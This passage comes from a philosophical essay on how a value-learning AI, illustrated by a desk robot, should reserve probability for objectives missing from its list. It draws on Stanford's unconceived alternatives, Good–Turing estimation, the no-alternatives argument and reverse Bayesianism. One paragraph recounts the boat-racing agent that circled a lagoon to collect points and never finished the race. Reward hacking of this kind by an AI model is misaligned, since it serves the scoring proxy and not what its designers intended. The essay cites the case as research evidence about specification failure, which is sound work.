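In the later paper, Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford cannot say which fields his argument covers. Stanford exempts fields in which scientists have good reason to think their list of possible theories is complete. But the scientists in his own cases were confident of this and were wrong, so the appearance of a complete list is poor evidence that it is complete. It is also unclear how far a historical failure generalizes. Modern genetics differs so much from Darwin's theory that Darwin's oversight may tell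 us little about it.

These objections weaken the claim that missing theories probably exist, but they don't show that current lists of theories are complete. Ruhmkorff accepts that defenders of current theories still have to provide evidence on this point. In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom bases a version of the argument on that burden of proof, without induction from past to present. He argues that anyone who believes a theory because it is well confirmed needs a reason to think it would still be well confirmed if all the unconceived alternatives were known. This version doesn't estimate the probability of a missing theory, so a Bayesian can't use it to assign a number to the catch-all.

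Ruhmkorff proposes that scientists may choose how optimistic to be. He compares them to masons working on a cathedral they will not live to see finished, because evidence that scientists have exhausted the alternatives might arrive only after generations of unsuccessful searching. Until then, he suggests, some scientists may work better if they believe their theories, because constant doubt would sap their motivation and take effort to maintain. These benefits depend on human psychology, so they give a robot's designers no comparable reason to set its reserve low.

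### Whether scientists now search better

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith offered a more hopeful reply to Stanford in 2008. Darwin, Galton and Weismann each missed alternatives, but other biologists found them within a few decades. A large community can search better than any of its members, and today's scientific communities are much larger and better connected than those of the nineteenth century.

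Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, answers that scientists have also become less free to pursue unorthodox ideas. Many early scientists lived on private wealth and could study what they liked, whereas most academic scientists must now persuade a panel of peers to fund each project. In one experiment he cites, reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above equally strong studies of unorthodox ones. Scientists under 40 also receive a smaller share of the US National Institutes of Health's competitive research awards, which fell from more than half in 1980 to under 17% in 2003.

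Stanford concludes that modern science is more vulnerable to unconceived alternatives than earlier science was, but his evidence doesn't establish this. Grant statistics and reviewers' preferences show pressure towards orthodoxy, but they don't measure how many serious theories a community overlooks. Stanford also admits that it is hard to weigh this pressure against the advantages of a larger scientific community.

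In this dispute, both sceptics and believers should examine how people have searched for rivals. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the probability of a missing rival depends on how a scientific community is organised and how much time has passed. If people with the freedom and incentive to find rivals have searched for a long time without success, that is some evidence that there are none. Philosophers call this the no-alternatives argument. A list of objectives that a small team wrote for a new product has no such search behind it.

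### Carrying the argument over to objectives

A value learner also reasons by elimination, so it depends in the same way on having the person's objective on its list. But estimating how often lists of objectives are incomplete requires evidence about objectives, because the history of physics or biology gives no direct estimate.

Jellema faces a similar difficulty in applying the argument to criminal trials. Courts don't usually have reason to expect a long series of new explanations of the same crime, whereas historians of science might expect new theories. Jellema therefore looks for signs in the particular case that an explanation may have been missed, such as police investigating only one suspect, or illogical jumps in time in both the prosecution's and the defence's stories. A value learner's designers could likewise ask whom they consulted and what kinds of objective they looked for,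 instead of relying on a general history of people overlooking alternatives.

Designers do have records of considerations they left out. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

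This case shows that designers can leave something important out of a reward even when they have thought of it. They knew that the point of a race is to finish it, but they had not put that into the reward. Published failures are also a biased sample, since researchers have less reason to write about rewards that worked. Such cases therefore support reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis more clearly than they support Stanford's claim about the limits of imagination.

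Moral change offers a closer parallel. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably committing some serious wrong without knowing it, since most other societies have done so and ours is unlikely to be the exception. He also argues, without relying on history, that there are so many ways to go badly wrong that we are unlikely to avoid them all, even if each particular mistake is improbable.

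In many past moral failures, however, people could already conceive of the alternative. Aristotle defended slavery even though he reported that some people considered it contrary to nature. Williams's second argument likewise covers mistakes that people can already name. A learner could include such possibilities on its explicit list, so they don't by themselves call for a catch-all. Some later concerns were unavailable, since nobody in 1850 could have formed a view about who should have access to their genome, but even that concern might be an old value, privacy, applied to a new fact.

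The relevance of moral change also depends on which objective the learner is trying to find. If it is trying to find what its owner wants now, later changes in moral opinion don't show that it misunderstood her, because she may have wanted something that her descendants condemn. If it is trying to find what is right, or what she would want after reflection, moral change is much more relevant, but someone must still argue that the change was a correction and not just a change in attitude.

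People know something about their own values, which is a reason to expect fewer missing objectives than missing theories. The desk robot's owner can interrupt it and explain that the papers were in order, whereas a physicist gets no such explanation from electrons when a theory has left something out. The owner may recognise the mistake even if she would not have mentioned order beforehand, so a designer who consults her can find a missing objective without having to think of it first.

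This advantage has limits, because people can be wrong about why they choose what they do. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason. The study shows that people's explanations of their choices can leave out what influenced them, though it doesn't reveal a hidden objective, since the shoppers may not have valued position. So the owner's complaint is good evidence that the robot has made a mistake, but her account of what she wants may still be incomplete.

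A different objection is that there may be no single true objective to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that a utility function exists if judgements about which options are acceptable fit together in certain ways, and that this doesn't require moral facts of some special kind. The judgements may not fit together if a person has values she cannot rank against each other.

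Suppose the owner finds a clear desk and ordered papers equally acceptable. A scoring function that represents this must give both the same top score. The robot then offers to clear the desk and bring coffee. She prefers this to a clear desk alone, so it must score higher than a clear desk, and therefore higher than ordered papers. Yet she may still find ordered papers acceptable, because she has no way to weigh coffee against order. No scoring function can represent all of these judgements.

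If a person has no objective function of the kind listed, then none of the listed objectives is correct and the catch-all is true, but adding another objective of the same kind would not help. A high credence in "none of the above" can therefore mean either that the right function is missing from the list or that the person has no such function. Stanford's argument supports only the first of these, because it concerns alternatives that someone could eventually formulate.

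### What designers miss and what the machine cannot express

A value learner's omissions depend on both what its designers have thought of and what its features can express, so there are four possibilities for the desk robot.

| | The robot's features can express it | The robot's features cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| The designers have thought of it | Neatness within five minutes, which they forgot to list | The order of the papers, which they decided not to track |
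| The designers have not thought of it | Keeping a few sheets loose so that the desk looks in use | Stacking papers by how urgent they feel to the owner |

Induction from people's past oversights can suggest that designers have missed an objective, but it doesn't determine which objectives the machine can express. A program that searched through functions of the number of loose sheets could find one that scores highest at five sheets, even if no designer had imagined wanting exactly five.

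Once engineers have an objective in mind, they can test the robot's limits directly, without a historical argument. For example, they can set up two desks that differ only in the order of the papers and check whether any of the robot's features differs between them. But they can test only for differences they have thought of, so the record of designers' oversights is still relevant to how confident they should be after a series of successful tests.

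The machine's features also limit the evidence it keeps. Rowbottom imagines archaeologists in 1850 who find pictures of ducks throughout the temples and graves of an ancient civilisation and conclude that its people held ducks sacred. Later, someone discovers the remains of an unknown animal, the rabbit, and a young archaeologist realises that the pictures could show rabbits instead. The archaeologists can check this because they still have the pictures. If the desk robot has stored only the number of loose sheets, it cannot re-examine its records of the owner in the same way. An engineer can add a feature for the order of the papers, but those records will not show what order she put them in.

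## How much probability to reserve

The desk robot's residual credence of 0.1 has so far been assumed without justification. Its designers have reason to suspect that their list of objectives is incomplete, but they also need a reason to choose 0.1 over 0.001 or 0.5.

### What Cromwell's rule requires

Since the list of hypotheses could be incomplete, Cromwell's rule requires a reserve above zero, but it sets no other minimum. Lindley wrote that people should leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese, and that it could be as small as one in a million.

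In 1955, John Kemeny and Abner Shimony each defended a version of the rule with an argument about bets, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Suppose the robot gives the catch-all a credence of zero and accepts any bet that looks fair by its own credences. It would agree, for no payment, to hand over $100 if its list turned out to be wrong, so it could lose money but never gain any. A robot with a reserve of 0.001 would demand at least ten cents first, so the argument doesn't apply to it, or to a robot with any other positive reserve.

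Some philosophers doubt that every proposition that could be true must get a positive probability. If someone spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, the proposition that the coin is exactly fair gets a probability of zero, although it could be true. Easwaran (2014) describes propositions that an agent can't rule out even though any positive real number would be too high a credence in them. One reply is to give them an infinitesimal credence, which is above zero but smaller than every positive real number. This would technically satisfy Cromwell's rule, but it wouldn't help a value learner. An infinitesimal multiplied by any ordinary likelihood ratio is still infinitesimal, so no finite number of corrections would make the reserved probability large enough to matter.

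Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that only infinitely strong evidence could bring a probability down to exactly zero, so a positive reserve can shrink but not vanish. Cromwell's rule permits either a large or a small reserve, but the size determines how much evidence the robot needs before it takes the catch-all seriously. A reserve of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. If a correction is ten times as probable under the catch-all as under the list, the odds become 10 to 9, and the robot should think its list is probably wrong. With a reserve of one in a million, the robot would need six such corrections to reach the same conclusion.

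Subjective Bayesians, who accept any prior that obeys the rules of probability, often reply that shared evidence will eventually bring different people's opinions together. This reply is less reassuring here, because a robot with no likelihood for the catch-all can't work out how the evidence should change the probability it reserves.

### Counting the kinds seen only once

Designers could instead look at how often new kinds of correction have appeared so far. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1991) notes that classical theories of induction fix the number of possible kinds in advance, and that Augustus De Morgan proposed a way to relax this in 1838. Statisticians call the general problem species sampling, after the example of a biologist who has caught some animals and wants to know whether the next will belong to a new species. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on it together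 at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) recounts.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose engineers sort the owner's last 200 corrections into 12 kinds. Six kinds occurred once each, two occurred twice each, and four account for the other 190. The estimated chance that the next correction will be of a new kind is 6/200, or 3%.

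To see why this works, let pⱼ be the probability that a correction is of kind j. The chance that kind j is still unseen after n corrections is (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. The average probability that the next correction is new is therefore

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ

where the sum runs over all kinds, seen and unseen. The average number of kinds that appear exactly once in n corrections is n Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives almost the same sum, with an exponent that is smaller by one, which makes little difference when n is large.

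This derivation assumes that the corrections are independent and their probabilities stay the same. Learning tends to break this assumption. Once the robot leaves the coffee cup alone, the owner stops correcting it about the cup, so the mix of later corrections changes. A robot that has only worked on desks also has no sample of the corrections it would get in a kitchen.

The estimate also depends on how the corrections are sorted into kinds. If the robot records only whether a sheet moved, its 200 corrections might fall into two common kinds, and the estimate would be zero. If it records the exact position of every sheet, all 200 might be different, and the estimate would be 100%. The engineers' figure of 3% reflects their own categories, which will include restoring the order of the papers only if they have thought of order.

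Even with stable sampling and clear kinds, no method of estimating the chance of a new kind works for every possible distribution. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple proof, measuring error as a proportion of the true chance. This measure suits small probabilities because an estimate of 0.1% when the truth is 1% is off by less than a percentage point, but makes new kinds look ten times rarer than they are. The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in this sense when there are many rare kinds whose probabilities shrink slowly, as a power of their rank, though it may need a lot of data. If the probabilities shrink with the square of the rank, halving the typical error takes about 16 times as many observations.

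### Bayesian models of new kinds

The Good–Turing estimate can itself break Cromwell's rule. If the engineers had seen every kind at least twice, it would give new kinds no chance at all. Bayesian species-sampling models avoid this by starting from a prior over the unknown mix of kinds. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, review a popular one, the Pitman–Yor process. After n observations of k different kinds, the probability that the next is new is

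(s + dk) / (s + n)

The discount d is at least 0 and less than 1, and a higher value means a larger number of rare kinds. The scale s sets how much novelty to expect at the start.

Balocchi and colleagues explain the formula with an urn that, when s is positive, starts with a single black ball of weight s. The chance of drawing a ball is proportional to its weight. Drawing a coloured ball means observing a familiar kind, and another ball of that colour is added with weight 1. Drawing the black ball means discovering a new kind, so a ball of a new colour is added with weight 1 − d, and the black ball's weight increases by d. Further discoveries are therefore more likely after a discovery than after a familiar observation.

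With d = 0.5 and s = 1, the 200 corrections give a probability of 7/201, or about 3.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the designers set s to 10, the estimate rises to 7.6%. Balocchi and colleagues prove that, if the model is right, no amount of data will reveal s, although enough data will reveal d. The estimate therefore always depends partly on the prior, though the influence of s fades if d is positive and new kinds keep appearing.

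Estimating further ahead is harder. Good and George Toulmin extended the estimate to the number of new kinds in a further m observations, after n so far. With r = m/n, they add r times the number of kinds seen once, subtract r² times the number seen twice, add r³ times the number seen three times, and so on. For the next 100 corrections, this gives 0.5 × 6 − 0.25 × 2, or about 2.5 new kinds. For the next 600, r is 3, and a single kind that had occurred 40 times would subtract 3⁴⁰, about 12 quintillion, from the estimate. Statisticians have modified the formula to fix this problem, but without assumptions about the distribution, even the best methods can extrapolate only to a further sample about log n times as large as the existing one. For 200 corrections, that is roughly another thousand.

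The 3% figure estimates the chance that the next correction will be of a new kind. Even if exact, it would not be the robot's residual credence, which is the probability that the owner's objective is missing from the list. An owner who only wants neatness, which is on the list, may show it in a new way. An owner who wants her papers in order, which is not on the list, may keep making a familiar correction.

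The estimate also ignores how much each kind matters, because species-sampling methods use only the counts. Six one-off corrections about the angle of a pen give the same 3% as six that each stop the robot from throwing away a will. A consideration that comes up once in ten thousand corrections hardly affects the estimate, even if it is the one the owner cares about most.

### When a failed search is evidence

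The no-alternatives argument relies on another kind of evidence, a search for rivals that found none. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that experiments would reveal a Higgs mechanism, a way for particles to acquire mass, largely because they knew of no other approach that fitted the data. They were much less confident about any particular version of it. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that such reasoning can be sound.

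Call the theory H. It is empirically adequate if it agrees with all past and future observations. A rival is another theory that satisfies the same theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and makes different predictions. The scientists don't know how many rivals exist, or how difficult they are to find, given the skills and resources available. The theorem has five conditions:

1. Given the number of rivals, learning that the search failed doesn't change the probability that H is adequate.
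2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of rivals.
3. More rivals never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More rivals never make H more likely to be adequate.
5. For at least two possible numbers of rivals, the larger number makes both the failure of the search and the adequacy of H strictly less likely.

If all five hold, a failed search raises the probability that H is adequate, because it is evidence that H has few rivals, and H is more likely to be adequate if it has few rivals. This result holds even if there might be infinitely many rivals, as long as the scientists aren't certain that there are.

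Suppose neatness has either no rivals or four, with equal probability. It is adequate with probability 0.9 if it has none and 0.2 if it has four, so the overall probability that it is adequate is 0.55. A search for rivals is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are four rivals, an easy search misses them all with probability 0.1 and a hard one with probability 0.9. If there are none, every search fails. The search therefore fails with probability 0.75, and a failed search raises the probability that neatness is adequate from 0.55 to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

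The same failure raises the probability of a hard search from 50% to 63%, a slightly larger increase. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a rival may support "this problem is too difficult for us" more than it supports the theory. Which it supports more depends on numbers that scientists will judge differently.

A machine that searches in a limited language has a more serious problem. The desk robot could test a million functions of its features and find none that explains the owner's behaviour better than neatness does. But it would have missed any objective that depends on the order of the papers, because its language can't express one. The chance of missing such rivals is 1 however many there are, so the fifth condition doesn't hold and the failed search provides no evidence about their number.

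The first condition is also doubtful. Because the robot's language lacks a feature for order, the search fails and the robot's listed objectives are more likely to be wrong. The failure is therefore related to whether neatness is adequate, even when the number of rivals is held fixed.

The search can still reduce part of the reserve. Suppose the robot's 10% reserve consists of 6% for objectives that it could express but hasn't listed, and 4% for objectives that it can't express. If the true objective is expressible but unlisted, the search finds it 90% of the time, and otherwise it finds nothing. After an empty search, the reserve falls to 4.9%, because the part for unlisted objectives drops to 0.6% while the part for inexpressible ones rises slightly, to 4.2%. Even a perfect search would leave the total at about 4.3%. Reducing it further would require a search in a richer language, for example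 by asking the owner.

This calculation still depends on the initial split between 0.06 and 0.04. For the analogous problem in science, Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at the record of similar theories. If a research programme's theories have often made successful predictions, that is some reason to think that each had few rivals, and scientists can expect the same of the programme's next theory. The desk robot's manufacturer could get a more direct estimate by choosing 100 homes at random, not just ones where the list had already failed, and having engineers interview the owners. If they found a missing objective in 8 of them, 8% would be a reasonable starting point for a similar home, though probably too low, since the engineers would still miss objectives that neither they nor the owners could put into words.

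### A number, an interval or neither

Designers who lack such an audit have little guidance. Smithson (2019), in *Incompletely Known Sample Spaces*, observes that there are very few guidelines for forming beliefs when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, and very little research on how people do it. A single number may suggest more knowledge than the designers have. They could instead use an interval, such as 2% to 20%, and update both ends by Bayes' rule. Or they could follow Shimony and leave the catch-all without a numerical probability.

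The table compares these choices for two pieces of evidence, taken separately. The first is the failed search just described. The second is a correction that has a probability of 0.3 under the catch-all and an average probability of 0.03 under the listed objectives.

| Initial reserve | After the failed search | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9% | 53% |
| 2% to 20% | 0.9% to 10% | 17% to 71% |
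| No number | Odds multiplied by 0.46 | Odds multiplied by 10 |

Designers who decline to give a number can therefore still say that, if the split inside the reserve is right, the failed search cuts the odds of a missing objective by more than half, whatever those odds were. But they can't say whether a missing objective is now likely or unlikely.

The interval gives an answer to that question, though often a vague one. After the correction, a missing objective could be anything from fairly unlikely to quite likely. If the designers also allow the correction's probability under the catch-all to be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5, the range widens to between 0.7% and 81%. The ends of the interval need a justification too, since nothing in the evidence may favour 2% over 1%. If designers avoid choosing ends by letting the reserve start anywhere between 0 and 1, it could still be anywhere between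 0 and 1 after the correction, because every final value can be reached from some initial value.

Ruhmkorff suggests in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that scientists may choose how optimistic to be. This is compatible with an interval, since it permits a range of credences in the catch-all, including vague ones, and can still forbid 0 and 1. For a robot, I think an interval with a stated source for each end is the most honest of the three. The lower end might come from the audit, and the upper end from the worst record among the manufacturer's earlier products. A single number is easier to use, however, and does little harm if the robot would reach the same conclusions anywhere in the interval.

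### Repeated withdrawals

Earman argued that with any fixed reserve, each new theory that takes its initial probability from the catch-all leaves less for later theories, until a new one has, in his words, "not much of a fighting chance".

Suppose the robot's reserve is 0.1 and each new objective takes half of what is left. The first gets 0.05, the second 0.025 and the tenth about 0.0001. The tenth starts with about a five-hundredth of the first one's probability, only because the engineers thought of it later. Smaller withdrawals would spread the reserve more evenly, but however the designers divide it, at most ten later objectives can start with 0.01 or more.

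How much this matters depends on how much evidence the robot will get. Ten halvings reduce a probability about a thousandfold, and three corrections that are each ten times as probable under the new objective as under its rivals would make up for that. Starting a late objective at a low probability is therefore acceptable if the robot receives hundreds of corrections, but not if it has to act after a single one.

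A Bayesian who gives the catch-all no definite probability avoids the difficulty, since nobody can say that an unspecified reserve is running out. But the difficulty returns as soon as the designers choose a number.

They could also raise the reserve when they discover something. In the Pitman–Yor model, if the owner's 201st correction is of a new kind, the chance that the next will also be new rises from 3.5% to 3.7%. If the 201st is of a familiar kind, the chance falls very slightly. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* also supports raising the reserve, since it suggests that one discovery may be a reason to expect more. If the new theory's share came only out of the reserve, every discovery would shrink the reserve. To raise it, the robot would have to take probability away from speed and neatness.

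## Revising beliefs when a new objective is formulated

Suppose an engineer suggests that the desk robot's owner cares about the order of her papers. The robot has to give this objective a probability and decide how much of that probability to take from each of speed, neatness and the catch-all. It also has to decide whether corrections it saw before anyone had thought of the objective count as evidence for it. Bayes' rule doesn't settle either question, because it applies to a fixed list of objectives.

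Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, add a second rule that applies when the list of hypotheses grows. They call their position open-minded Bayesianism and base it on Shimony's idea of a catch-all with no numerical probability.

### The inspector's third hypothesis

In one example, a food inspector visits a restaurant anonymously, orders five dishes and tests each one for salmonella with a paper strip. She assumes that the strips are always accurate. Each dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips come out positive.

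The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it is careless. If the inspector initially thought the two hypotheses equally probable, she should now think a careless kitchen 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one. But five positives out of five would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so she wonders whether the strips are contaminated. If they are, every test will come out positive, whatever is in the food.

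She can take this idea seriously without ordering another dish. Suppose she assigns a prior of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated and splits the remaining 0.99 equally among the other hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of five positives | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 0.495 | 0.0000000001 | almost 0 |
| Careless kitchen | 0.495 | 0.00032 | 1.6% |
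| Contaminated strips | 0.01 | 1 | 98.4% |

With equal priors, contaminated strips would be 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Either way, the inspector now favours a hypothesis that was missing from her list, though she has observed nothing new. These figures assume that one of the three hypotheses is true.

The new hypothesis also changes how she should describe her evidence. She had recorded five infected dishes, but she observed only five positive strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that an inquirer should keep the raw data intact, since a later hypothesis may require reinterpreting them.

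### Symbols, silence and a mixture

The vocal version of open-minded Bayesianism writes the catch-all into every calculation, but only as symbols. Let τ be its prior and x its likelihood for the five positives. The careful and careless kitchens then share what is left, with a prior of (1 − τ)/2 each, and the posterior of a careless kitchen is

½(1 − τ) × 0.00032 / [½(1 − τ)(0.0000000001 + 0.00032) + τx]

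Calculating this number requires values for τ and x. But the ratio between the two kitchens, like Salmon's ratios, doesn't depend on the catch-all and is still exactly 3.2 million to 1.

When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she splits τ between the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all. She sets these priors as if she had thought of the strips before lunch, then applies Bayes' rule to the five results she already has.

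The silent version drops the symbols. The inspector's probabilities are all conditional on the truth being on her current list, and she assigns no probability to that condition. When a new hypothesis arrives, she directly chooses a posterior p for it and multiplies the posteriors of the old hypotheses by 1 − p. If she chooses 0.9 for contaminated strips, the posterior of a careless kitchen falls from almost 1 to almost 0.1. But nothing ties her choice to the five positive test results, so she could equally well have chosen 0.001.

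Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid. The inspector stays silent about the catch-all during ordinary work and becomes vocal only when her list of hypotheses changes. She then takes a prior for the new hypothesis out of the catch-all, updates on the old evidence, and becomes silent again. This procedure produces the 98% in the table.

The hybrid gives old evidence a role that standard Bayesianism cannot give it, but it never yields an unconditional belief. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that their rules determine what an agent should believe only on the supposition that the truth is among the listed hypotheses. They also leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside the model, though they note that very low likelihoods across the whole list may prompt an agent to look.

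### Keeping the old ratios

In all three versions, a careless kitchen remains 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one after the third hypothesis arrives. Two economists had reached the same rule by studying choices. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, gave it its name. Ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism adds possibilities and scales down the old ones in proportion. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B,

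P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) explains the rule with a weather forecast. Someone gives a credence of 0.4 to cold rain and 0.1 to cold snow, then realises that tomorrow might be misty instead. If they give mist a credence of 0.2, cold rain falls to 0.32 and cold snow to 0.08, so rain is still four times as probable as snow.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. They define a state of the world as a complete list of what each available act would lead to. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence, as Europeans did when syphilis became a risk of sex, raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four original states in two.

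The key assumption is that a discovery doesn't change anyone's preference between options that differ only in the old states. Suppose someone would rather win a prize in cold rain than in cold snow. Neither bet pays anything in mist, so hearing about mist seems to give them no reason to change that preference. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, this assumption implies that the old probability ratios stay the same.

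The rule doesn't determine how much probability the mist should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't dictate a prior either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) shows that if the outcomes of different acts are independent, the probabilities of the newly discovered outcomes are enough to fix the whole new distribution. For example, whether fracking contaminates groundwater probably has little to do with whether a cargo of liquefied gas explodes. But the risk of catching HIV from a shared needle is not independent of the risk from unprotected sex, because both depend on how common the virus is.

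A robot that assigns a numerical probability to a catch-all can satisfy reverse Bayesianism without lowering the probabilities of the objectives it has already formulated. If it moves 0.05 from the catch-all to a new objective, the order of the papers, speed stays at 0.6 and neatness at 0.3. De Canson defends this account of discovery in general. On her view, a person who thinks of a new possibility divides "something else" more finely without expanding the total range of possibilities.

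### When a new possibility bears on old ones

Becoming aware of a new hypothesis should sometimes change the ratio between the probabilities of old ones. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes a person who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then somebody points out that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair should now seem less probable relative to warm friendship, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio fixed.

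Warm friends are the kind of people who would plan a party, so the party doesn't rule out warm friendship in the way that mist rules out rain. Wenmackers and Romeijn assume that a new theory excludes the old ones, and Karni and Vierø build a similar restriction into their states. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be sound within those limits, but deny that it is a general requirement of rationality.

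In another of their cases, a new property divides the existing possibilities without adding a new rival. Someone is wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when it occurs to her that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so easy language seems likely, and she associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more probable relative to a comedy, although the list of genres hasn't changed.

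A defender of the rule could describe this as two events. First she considers the difficulty of the language and keeps her old ratios, and then she learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find the second event artificial because she hasn't observed anything new in between. On their own view, a discovery can reshape the whole set of possibilities. Aronowitz objects that this view allows so much freedom that it is hard to say what would count against it.

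They propose a narrower rule that keeps the ratio between the probabilities of A and B if the new possibilities exclude both or have no bearing on the choice between them. Mahtani tests this rule on two cases with the same logical form.

In one example, a guest hears singing from the shower in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest assigns a credence of 0.5 to each being the singer, and then realises that there might be another tenant. It is natural for Bob and the landlord to lose probability equally, so that the probability of "the singer is a tenant" rises above 0.5. The narrower rule gives this result.

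In the other case, someone is about to see the toss of a fair coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then learns that some coins of this kind show Stonehenge instead. Heads and the lion each had probability 0.5, and both exclude Stonehenge, so the rule requires them to stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads drops to 0.45, even though the coin is fair. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the whole 0.1 should come from the lion's probability.

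A rule that considers only which possibilities exclude or include others can't get both cases right. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing the change into two stages. An agent first settles what the new possibilities are and how they relate to the old ones, then extends its probabilities to them. A rule like reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage, so nobody can judge it without an account of the first. This seems right about the coin, where the mistake is treating "tails" and "lion" as interchangeable after they have become distinct possibilities, but the division moves much of the difficulty into the first stage.

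### Expecting to think of something new

Reverse Bayesianism applies after a discovery. An agent may also know in advance that it will probably make one, without knowing what it will be. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use a principle called awareness reflection to connect such expectations to present beliefs. It extends a principle that van Fraassen proposed for ordinary changes of opinion. An agent's credence in any proposition it can already consider should equal the average of the credences it expects to have after its awareness grows:

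P(A) = P(G₁) P₁(A) + P(G₂) P₂(A) + …

Here G₁, G₂, … are the ways the agent's awareness might develop, including not growing at all, and P₁, P₂, … are the credences it would have in each case. The agent can describe these cases without knowing their content, for example as "the engineers add an objective that I find fairly plausible".

Suppose the desk robot has no catch-all and is therefore certain that its owner wants speed or neatness. Engineers will review its list of objectives on Friday, and the robot thinks there is a 25% chance that they will add one. If they do, it expects to give the new objective a credence of 0.4. Its average future credence in "speed or neatness" is therefore 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.9, but its present credence is 1. To satisfy the principle, it must lower that credence to 0.9 now and assign the other 0.1 to a catch-all. If it expects to keep some doubt even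 after a review that finds nothing, the catch-all needs more than 0.1.

Steele and Stefánsson support the principle with a Dutch book argument, which describes a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. A bookmaker could sell the robot two tickets on Monday. One costs $100 and pays $100 if the owner wants speed or neatness. The other costs $10 and pays $40 if the engineers add an objective. Both prices are fair by the robot's credences.

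If the engineers add an objective, the second ticket pays $40, and the bookmaker buys back the first for $60, which is now its fair price. If they don't, the second ticket is worthless, and the bookmaker buys back the first for $100. In both cases the robot has spent $110 and received $100. With a reserve of 0.1, it would have paid only $90 for the first ticket and avoided the guaranteed loss.

This gives designers a reason to reserve a specific amount of probability for the catch-all, not just some amount. It also exposes a tension in using reverse Bayesianism without a catch-all. If a robot expects a new objective to arrive and plans to scale down the probabilities of its old ones when that happens, it already expects to become less confident in its current list.

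Awareness reflection sets the reserve from the robot's forecasts of how often reviews will succeed and how plausible their findings will seem, though, and both forecasts need support. It also assumes that later credences will be better informed than present ones. A robot that expects a prankster to edit its list has no reason to adopt the resulting credences in advance. The principle also doesn't determine what the new credences should be after a discovery.

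### A stream of overfitted hypotheses

If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the truth, its predictions of the next observation converge with probability 1 on the true probabilities as evidence comes in. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once somebody has formulated the true hypothesis. They found that it does if only a limited number of new hypotheses will ever arrive. If new ones can keep arriving forever, the silent, vocal and hybrid versions can all fail to converge.

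The silent version fails easily because the agent can give a new hypothesis any posterior it likes. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and this hypothesis is already on the list. New hypotheses keep arriving, each giving tails probability 1 on the next toss. If the agent gives each new hypothesis a posterior of 20%, it will repeatedly assign tails a probability of at least 20%, when the true figure is 10%.

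The hybrid version seems safer because a reserve of definite size limits the total prior probability available to new hypotheses. But Sterkenburg and de Heide show that this limit is not enough, because a hypothesis tailored to the data can overcome a small prior.

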